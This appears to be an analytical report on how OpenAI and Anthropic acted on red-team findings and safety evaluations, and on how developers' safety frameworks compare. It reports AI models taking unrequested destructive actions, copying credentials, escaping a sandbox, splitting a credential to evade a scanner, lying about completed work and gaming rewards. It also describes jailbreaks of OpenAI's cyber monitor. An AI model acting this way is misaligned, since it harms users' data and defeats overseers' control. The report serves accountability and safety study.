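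OpenAI judged the universal jailbreaks "not blocking" and promised to fix them. It also said it would patch the gaps from both campaigns over time and use the confirmed misses to test the monitor. It gave no deadline and didn't say how many bypasses, or what kind, would have stopped the launch, so outsiders can't tell whether six came close.

UK AISI tested GPT-5.3-Codex with the monitor switched on and developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. The jailbreak succeeded on nearly four-fifths of the prohibited requests that OpenAI had supplied, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI published this result without saying whether it had fixed the weakness or planned to.

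OpenAI concluded from its own campaigns that bypassing the monitor took a high level of effort. Red teamers spent an average of 229 hours per complete universal jailbreak. But that average includes groups that found nothing, and OpenAI noticed that more skilled groups succeeded faster. UK AISI's 10 hours is probably a better guide to how long a capable attacker would need, although AISI's bypass was less reliable than the six that worked on every test request.

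### Whether the other layers were enough

OpenAI argued that it could release the model because the monitor was only one layer of protection. It had also trained the model to refuse harmful requests. It could warn, restrict or ban suspicious accounts, and it required people who often used the riskier cyber functions to verify their identity. OpenAI considered the remaining risk low enough because new bypasses would be hard to find, it could still catch anyone who found one, and it could respond quickly once a bypass became public.

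Layers like these help most when they fail independently. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of attacks and account reviewers would miss 20%. If the reviewers look at every account, only 2% of attacks get past both. If they look only at accounts the monitor has flagged, they never see the 10% it missed, and those attacks get through.

OpenAI's system was closer to the second arrangement. OpenAI looked more closely at an account when the Safety Reasoner flagged its sessions, so a bypass that evaded this monitor could also keep reviewers from seeing the attacker's account. OpenAI also had investigators who could find attackers through threat intelligence. The refusal training is separate from the monitor too, but it had presumably also failed in a complete bypass, which required the model to produce prohibited content. The campaigns used GPT-5.2 models, and GPT-5.3-Codex complied with OpenAI's cyber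 policy more often than one of them and slightly less often than the other.

A better argument for the layers is that a serious cyberattack takes many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that an attacker would need dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. A monitor that missed 90% of dangerous requests at random would miss every request in a run of 50 only about 0.5% of the time. The need for many steps protects against bypasses that succeed once, but much less against a universal jailbreak like the one the red teamers found, which can succeed at every step.

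An attacker would still have to develop the bypass from an account that OpenAI could ban, and 200 attempts at one request would give the monitor many chances to flag the activity. OpenAI acknowledged the residual risks that banned users might return under new identities and that false alarms might delay the discovery of a real attacker. On the difficult examples, only about a quarter of the answers the monitor flagged were dangerous.

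The best argument that releasing GPT-5.3-Codex was acceptable may be that the model was not yet very good at long attacks. Irregular, a security company that OpenAI asked to test it, found that it could not complete any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. OpenAI also wanted defenders to have the model, because the skills used to attack a network also help secure it.

But GPT-5.4 Thinking, released a month later, solved five of Irregular's 11 scenarios, and GPT-5.5 solved seven. A bypass that is tolerable on a weak model may not be on a stronger one, so OpenAI needed to reassess the risk for each new model to avoid the drift Vaughan described. In a blog post quoted by digit.fyi, OpenAI said it expected versions of its current safeguards to be sufficient for upcoming, more powerful models, though it later strengthened them considerably.

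### What happened to the promised fixes

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) does not mention the February bypasses or the 132 misses in its account of cyber safeguards. OpenAI also reported no new red-team campaign against the monitor.

However, OpenAI had changed its protections. In February, it counted sending some risky traffic to a less capable model as one of them. By March, it had stopped doing this. It was blocking individual messages for some customers and relying on action against accounts for others. The new protections may well have been better, but OpenAI published no test of them against the old bypasses.

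OpenAI gave a much fuller account of a reassuring result. In an appendix added on 17 March, it discussed a randomised trial of whether AI models helped novices with virology laboratory work. On the main measure, 5.2% of the novices with AI models completed the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5, which it had treated as "High" in biology as a precaution, had not reached that level, and it placed the similar GPT-5.4 mini below "High". It explained the trial's limitations at length and kept the "High" classification for its more capable models. OpenAI has good reason to say less about bypasses, because the details could help attackers, but publishing how many of the February bypasses it had fixed would reveal little.

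For GPT-5.5, OpenAI wrote that later versions of its safeguards were better at resisting "previously observed jailbreak strategies". These may include the ones from February, but OpenAI did not identify them. Its reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 contain more fixes, with very uneven evidence that they worked:

| Model | Finding on cyber safeguards | OpenAI's response | Evidence of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
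| GPT-5.5 | Outside red teamers found severe bypasses (number not given) | Changed the safeguards | The launch version blocked all the verified ones |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours | Updated the safeguards several times | UK AISI could not check, because of a fault in the version it received |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's automated search found an attack with a 10% success rate | Added safeguards | The same attack fell to 0% |
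| GPT-5.6 | Four private groups found bypasses (number not given) | "Mitigated" all of them before launch | No retest results given |
| GPT-5.6 | UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing | Worked to reproduce and mitigate each one | UK AISI expected to find similar ones |

The best-documented repair followed an automated attack on GPT-5.6. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks, then measured how many hacking tasks the model could complete with the best one. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of them, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10% at first and none after OpenAI added more protection. OpenAI says the first result guided its changes, so this finding probably passes the strict test. However, the retest covered only that attack, and an attacker would look for a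 different one.

UK AISI's results suggest that other bypasses remained easy to find. Its testers often needed only hours to get past GPT-5.6's safeguards, and their jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. UK AISI could now read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, which a real attacker could not, so the safeguards may still have improved since February. Still, OpenAI fixed the individual bypasses but accepted the general weakness, releasing GPT-5.6 while UK AISI expected more bypasses of the same kind.

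OpenAI says some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, so it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. It promised to keep testing after the launch. Its cyber safeguards for Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI also added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of a dangerous answer. These offer a new way to detect attacks, but they pass what they find to the same kind of safety monitor for a decision, so the layers are still linked.

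Outsiders can't tell from the published scores whether that monitor had improved. In July, OpenAI's system caught 80% of dangerous cyber answers in a difficult test, compared with 89% in February. But the two tests used different examples, and the July figure covers both stages of the monitoring system, while February's covers only the Safety Reasoner.

The February card is the most useful of the four for judging red-team findings, because OpenAI gave the hours, the number of submissions and the number of successes. Without such counts, a statement that "all findings" were mitigated could refer to three minor bypasses or 50 serious ones. Any criticism based on the February figures should take into account that OpenAI volunteered them, since a developer that publishes fewer numbers will look better without being any safer.

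OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site lists its cards and addenda, which by the autumn included those for the GPT-6 family. They are organised by model, so anyone following an old finding has to search each new card for any mention of it. The US health department makes this sort of check much easier by publishing a list of open recommendations. OpenAI could do the same without describing any technique, by numbering each finding and stating whether it was open, fixed or accepted.

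Other kinds of finding can also be missing from later reports. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's summary of Apollo's work on GPT-5.6 Sol has no figure for that task.

### Sol's unrequested actions

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI also found that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do serious things that nobody had asked for. The finding came from a simulation rather than from red teamers. OpenAI took its staff's coding sessions with AI agents and had both models continue from the same points, while another AI model imitated the computer system's responses. A monitor then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

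Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Sol did such things more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real use by its staff. OpenAI described the rates as low in absolute terms and saw no case of level 4, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

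In one real case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking, and later acknowledged that unsaved work might be lost. In another case, to keep a job running, it copied login credentials to a different machine without permission.

When OpenAI released Sol, it advised users to supervise the model's coding work, particularly on long tasks. It called reducing the behaviour a major focus of research for future models. So it disclosed the finding clearly, accepted the risk for this model and deferred the remedy to a later one. Supervision can help, but it leaves much of the work to customers, many of whom use a coding agent to avoid watching every step.

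Changing the model's instructions may have been an easier partial remedy. OpenAI suspected that Sol's greater persistence was partly to blame, and noticed that the problem could get worse when the instructions emphasised persistence. It had given earlier models cautious instructions to stop them overwriting users' data, but dropped these for GPT-5.6 after training the models to avoid overwriting without them. In tests, Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites but equally good at finishing a task without causing one. Dropping the instructions therefore seemed reasonable for overwriting, but the results do not cover copied credentials or disabled monitoring.

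Sol did better in other tests. In UK AISI's cyber evaluations, it tried to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, it misrepresented the work it had completed about 30% less often. The increase in severe actions may therefore occur mostly in long coding tasks, where an agent can also do the most damage.

OpenAI cautions that its severity levels are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards, so outsiders can't track the behaviour by comparing published rates. The simulation avoids this because it gives both models the same tasks and uses the same grader. If OpenAI runs Sol and its successor through it together, readers can see whether the promised research reduced the behaviour.

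## Case histories of decisions to release, delay or withdraw a model

In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after finding that it took more serious unrequested actions than its predecessor, then cancelled the launch of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over a similar problem. To explain why a developer accepts a risk once but not later, outsiders need to know what its staff knew at the time, who made the decision and what else was happening. They can partly reconstruct this for a few decisions since 2024, mostly from the developer's own account or from anonymous staff.

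### Two decisions about GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which relays a Washington Post report, the company had compressed its safety testing into one week. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressured to finish by a launch date that leaders had already set. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. Another said OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

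An OpenAI spokeswoman denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. An unnamed member of the preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, said the team had completed all the tests on a compressed schedule. The team member called this "just not the best way to do it" and said OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

The two sides agree that OpenAI did the tests quickly but disagree about whether that was good enough. Nobody reported a dangerous result that OpenAI overrode, and it is unclear whether a bad result would have stopped the launch. The party suggests that leaders did not expect one, but OpenAI could have cancelled it, and the company did hold back GPT-4o's voice feature for months while it did more safety tests. The tests may therefore have delayed the riskiest part of the product without being able to change the main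 launch date.

A year later, OpenAI overruled some of its testers and released an update to GPT-4o. The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

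OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the experts who tested the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company had no pre-release test for it.

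OpenAI relied on the user data and launched the model. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said that launching had been "the wrong call".

The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and its A/B tests use the same kind of rating to measure success. A model trained to please users would therefore probably do well in those tests. The testers' impressions were vague but did not depend on those ratings.

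Still, the warning may have looked weaker at the time than it does in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how many testers had misgivings, or how often testers had had misgivings about updates that turned out to be fine. If they had them about every second update, holding back each one would have caused frequent delays, most of them unnecessary.

Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI had used its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating false things) more to track progress than to stop releases. After the rollback, it committed to treating such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had called OpenAI's first account "relatively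 thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The second account is probably reliable on its main point, that OpenAI overruled its own experts and was wrong, because a company gains little by inventing such a story.

### A model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in mathematics. The company had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. A limited number of staff were using it under monitoring, and no customer had used it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that the model had also behaved in ways that existing tests had missed.

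In one case, OpenAI had the model attempt a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Although staff told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, the model followed the challenge's instructions to post on the public site GitHub. Its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness and got out. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later.

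OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session, because steps that look harmless individually can together produce a result nobody would approve. OpenAI then replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

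OpenAI documented this repair better than most of those in its system cards, since it replayed the situations that had gone wrong. But it published no counts, and the model did not always misbehave in the same way in the replays. The "low-severity" misses also included a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, but a rating based on the damage done can make a dangerous attempt look minor.

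Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that no law required OpenAI to withdraw the model. An employee who posts as Roon called it a "well loved system" and wrote that taking it down had slowed the company's internal work. Transformer also found that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose the GitHub incident, and that the May announcement praised the model's mathematics but didn't mention its misbehaviour. OpenAI gives no date for the pause, so outsiders can't tell how long staff kept using the model after the first warning. The withdrawal couldn't undo the leak, because other entrants had already used the model's method in their own record attempts.

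### Anthropic's halts before and after July

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cyber evaluations. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate incident.

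Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. For several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Meanwhile, it built a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen, moved high-risk tests into stronger isolation and asked outside testers to commit to similar precautions. By the end of August it had resumed both kinds of evaluation and most of the paused training.

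The incidents changed decisions that test results had not. Anthropic attributed the behaviour mainly to motivated reasoning (the models may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet) and to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in earlier system cards. Anthropic could not have predicted these particular incidents from those findings, because they did not show that a partner had left a connection open. But the company acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, and a known tendency to recklessness was a good reason to add a second.

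It had also mostly checked a sample of evaluation records afterwards instead of watching the tests live. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic's stock-market filing described four models that had reached outside systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. In one session, a model working on an impossible task found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system.

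Anthropic also describes acting on its own monitoring earlier, during the training of Mythos Preview. In February, staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had encouraged this behavior and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

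In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month. It had been producing them faster than staff could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which the company says it works hard to avoid. During the freeze, it flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks and reinstated those tasks only after fixing them.

Both decisions probably pass the strict test, because staff found a fault and the training then changed. A later experiment suggests that the faults mattered. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it behaved worse than it had before this training. But monitoring did not always lead to action. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks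 in use for longer.

Anthropic disclosed in an October filing that it had delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) of a new model by more than a month to protect the model's files from theft. On 30 November, Dario Amodei described what appears to be the same delay. He put it at six weeks or more, from November to January, and said it was also meant to improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic had also paused some model launches.

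One critic quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as moral restraint. The filing makes it unlikely that Amodei invented the security reason in November, but it doesn't settle how much of the delay was for safety. Amodei didn't name any test result that led to the delay. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but not that an evaluation changed its plans.

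### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before its developer conference, it said it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (relayed in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

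GPT-6.1 Astra's test results were mixed. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less inclined than before to give up on hard tasks. But The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which Jain did not name. OpenAI gave the poor results on honesty and scope more weight than an improvement that users would probably have liked. It had promised to do so after the GPT-4o rollback, having let good results with users outweigh its testers' unease about that model in 2025.

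GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of a test result stopping a launch, but OpenAI had released Sol despite a similar finding. Astra may have been much worse. OpenAI published no rates for Astra, so outsiders can't compare the two.

Alternatively, OpenAI may have raised its standard. Between the two decisions, it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, reached government websites and accessed an Australian health database. The week before it shelved the model, it said it would pause training its top models on tasks that use outside tools. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the Hugging Face breach had started a broader shift in how the companies thought about scaling safely. If OpenAI did raise its standard, the same test results might not have stopped the launch in the spring.

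Developers publish system cards for the models they release, so the public may learn less about a bad evaluation result if it stops a release than if the developer launches the model anyway.

### Staff warnings about unreleased models

Jain was describing the standard for models that OpenAI gives to users. A developer can withhold a model from customers and still let its own staff use it. On 24 November 2026, Axios published a report on staff concerns about unreleased models, based on more than two dozen sources at or close to OpenAI and Anthropic. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their claims. Many employees wondered whether the newest internal models were too powerful to release. Some of the most advanced systems reportedly gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems were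 fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if this put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI's long-horizon model supports Anthropic's first point, since it caused problems outside the company even though no customer ever used it.

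Two dozen sources are much harder to dismiss than the three behind the GPT-4o story, and part of what they said has support on the record. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The fear about executives is weaker evidence because it concerns what executives might do. The published accounts identify no launch that went ahead despite a bad test result. Staff consider a model too dangerous to release and the company has not released it, which is also what would happen if the safety process were working.

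Amodei's essay appeared six days after the Axios report, but the report can't have caused Anthropic's delay, which the company had already disclosed in October. The same employees may have influenced the decision earlier by raising their concerns internally.

### What made it easier to act

The decisions to stop or delay something differ in what set them off and in what they cost:

| Decision | What prompted it | What the developer gave up | What it could fall back on |
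|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o, April 2025 | Behaviour in public use | A popular update | The previous version |
| Anthropic discards training, February 2026 | Monitoring | Three days of training | An earlier checkpoint |
| Anthropic freezes training tasks, April 2026 | Monitoring and a backlog of checks | About a month of changes | Not stated |
| OpenAI withdraws its long-horizon model, by mid-2026 | Incidents in internal use | Staff access to a valued tool | Its other models |
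| Anthropic halts evaluations and some training, summer 2026 | Incidents during evaluations | Several weeks of some training | The rest of its training |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests, after several incidents | A launch planned for October | GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, autumn 2026 | No test or incident named | Six weeks or more | Its current models |

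Only the February and April halts were prompted by monitoring or test results alone. As in the earlier worked example, both led to repairs rather than a cancelled launch.

An incident is harder to dismiss than a test score. Staff can say that a test was artificial or that its result was a false alarm, but they can't deny that a model posted its work on GitHub. An incident can also involve outsiders, whom the company may have to notify. Incidents and test results are not always easy to separate, since OpenAI's model escaped during a benchmark and Anthropic's models reached real systems during cyber tests. In those cases, however, each company changed its mind because of an accident during the test, not because of the result the test was designed to produce.

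Developers also seem more likely to act on an evaluation when its results are clear. OpenAI had two evaluations in which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, whereas the GPT-4o testers had only a feeling they could not explain.

A developer loses less by stopping a release if it already has a substitute, because it gives up only what the new model would have added. In the worked example, the developer that launched a flagged model stood to gain 100 units and expected to lose 70. If its existing model would have earned 60 of those 100 units anyway, the new one would add only 40, less than the expected loss, and the developer would cancel. OpenAI was in a similar position in September, with GPT-6 Astra already on the market. A developer that has no recent model, or has fallen behind a rival, has more to lose by waiting.

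How much a delay hurts a developer depends largely on its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic warned in its filing that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. But the filing had already disclosed a delay, and many other things can move a share price in one day.

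None of these conditions guarantees that a developer will act. OpenAI launched Sol even though it had a clear result for the model from a direct comparison on the same tasks, and had GPT-5.5 to fall back on.

### Quiet delays and quiet overrides

Outsiders usually learn of a delay from the developer's own announcement, and of an override when staff talk or something goes wrong. They may learn late or never, so nobody knows how many such decisions remain private. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Anthropic disclosed the training it had discarded in February only at the end of August, in a post defending its safety work.

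Decisions to overrule testers are even harder to see. After a GPT-4o update failed in front of hundreds of millions of people, OpenAI explained how it had overruled its testers. There would have been no post-mortem if the model had behaved well. The known cases therefore tend to be those that ended badly, which probably makes testers' warnings look more accurate than they may be in general.

Publicly known cases can give a misleading picture of how often developers act on worrying evaluation results. Suppose two developers each receive 100 such results, act on 60 and override 40. Outsiders learn of four overrides at each company. The first developer announces 30 of the decisions in which it acted, and the second announces five. The first then seems to have acted in 30 of 34 known cases (88%) and the second in five of nine (56%), although both acted on 60% of their results.

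Counting unreleased models doesn't show how often developers act on safety evaluations, since they hold models back for many reasons. Anthropic's staff made heavy use of an internal system called Model 2, which the company had no plans to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview is also a doubtful case. Anthropic kept it from the general public in April because of its hacking skills, but Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) notes that the company had never formally planned to make that version generally available. Governments can also influence release decisions. The Information linked a dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic to OpenAI's decision to show GPT-5.6 to a small group of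 partners first.

Withholding a model can also make it harder for outsiders to check the developer's stated reason for withholding it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic had given no false-alarm rates for Mythos Preview's security findings and no comparison with existing tools. In her view, keeping the model from independent evaluators served the company's "safety first" image and prevented experts from validating its claims. Anthropic could have addressed much of this criticism by giving a few independent experts access without releasing the model to the public.

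## What the safety frameworks commit developers to, and how they have been revised

Outsiders rarely learn why developers release or withhold a model, but they can read the commitments developers make beforehand in their published safety frameworks. Several groups have compared these frameworks and found that companies usually say who will decide whether to release a risky model but seldom say what evaluation result would make them withhold it. Some companies have also withdrawn or softened their firmest commitments.

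### Scoring twelve frameworks

The most detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have longer experience of rare disasters. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, for example, as a number of deaths from a biological attack.

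A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentions the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and averaged the scores within four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). The four areas count equally towards the total.

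Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, while Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 51%.

Much stronger promises appear possible, since some company has already made each of the promises behind the 51%. But that figure may overstate what a leading developer would find practical. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

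These scores don't measure how safe a company is. A company gets credit for having a capability threshold even if it set the threshold far too high. Small differences mean little, since the paper gives OpenAI's governance score as 35% in one place and 39% in another. SaferAI also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

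### Promises that begin with "may"

Stelling and colleagues gave lower scores to wording such as "we may consider" than to "we will". Most of the twelve companies used discretionary wording for serious steps such as pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, typically using words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would count. Nine scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead. A reader can therefore often find out who would decide how to respond to a finding, but not which findings would make the company stop.

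One criterion, whether a company keeps checking that its safeguards work, comes close to a conditional reassessment commitment. Google DeepMind got the highest score, 75%, for writing that it "may" update its mitigations and safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable.) This wording at least specifies a source of evidence, but Google DeepMind could go years without updating anything and not violate it.

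None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so all scored 0% on that criterion. This is consistent with METR's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which included negotiated vetoes and approvals.

There is a reasonable case for cautious wording, because nobody yet knows how to manage some of the risks, especially the loss of control over an AI system, and a detailed promise could commit a company to a safeguard that does not work. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools for improving risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. They add that an outside auditor checking what companies actually do could make up for some of the vagueness.

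Developers' actual practice can be better or worse than their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI as an example of worse practice, because it released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share evaluation results. OpenAI's practice may be better than its framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before each move, first from research to staff use and then to customers. OpenAI also says it should train frontier models without live internet access. It adopted these measures after the Hugging Face incident, while its main framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI is rewriting that framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). But even in November, OpenAI wrote only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions.

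### Two other comparisons

METR compared the same twelve companies' policies in December 2025, recording whether each policy contained a given element but not how strong the element was. All twelve explained how they would update their policies, but only eight set conditions for halting a model's development.

The thresholds METR quotes differ in whether they depend on competitors' releases. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so its baseline stays the same whatever other companies release. Meta's thresholds concern whether its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so every dangerous model that another company releases makes them harder to reach.

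The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers newer documents, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged their grades but set no fixed weights, so each expert could decide what mattered most. On frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have published no framework, still received a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

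The experts' main complaint was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. They also objected that thresholds are rarely numerical and that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group.

The index relies on public information and on survey answers from five of the nine companies, and the institute could not verify what companies told it. The institute's own experts did the grading for this area, but it borrowed SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence, so the index doesn't independently confirm SaferAI's results. The institute also has policy goals, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

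### What five developers have promised to review

Few promises in the frameworks are about revisiting a decision. The table gives the clearest ones from the five leading developers. The wording for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI comes from their 2025 frameworks, as quoted by METR and by Stelling and colleagues. Some of the wording may have changed, because these companies have been updating their frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approach.

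| Developer and framework | Trigger | Promised review or action | Deadline | Who decides | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | The calendar | A Risk Report, sometimes with outside review | Every three to six months, as set in version 3.0 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, as in version 2.2 | The report, with redactions |
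| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" | Safety Advisory Group reviews abilities and safeguards | Before release for "High", during development for "Critical" | Company leaders, whom the board can reverse | Main results for "major deployments" |
| OpenAI, same framework | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements | None | The same | A public acknowledgement |
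| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (2025) | Monitoring after release | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" | None | An "appropriate governance function" | No promise to publish test results |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Observations of models in use | "We will update our Framework" | None | A leadership team | Model documentation |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | None | "Regularly review" its own compliance | None | Not defined | Risk assessments |

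Only Anthropic has set itself a date that outsiders can check. Setting dates is practical, since Microsoft promises to re-evaluate its models at least every six months and G42 promises internal reports on its tests just as often.

Anthropic's promise to report by fixed dates leaves no room for dispute about when a report is due, but a dangerous model may appear the week after a report. The promise therefore works best alongside a trigger based on what a model can do, like OpenAI's, even though OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has met it.

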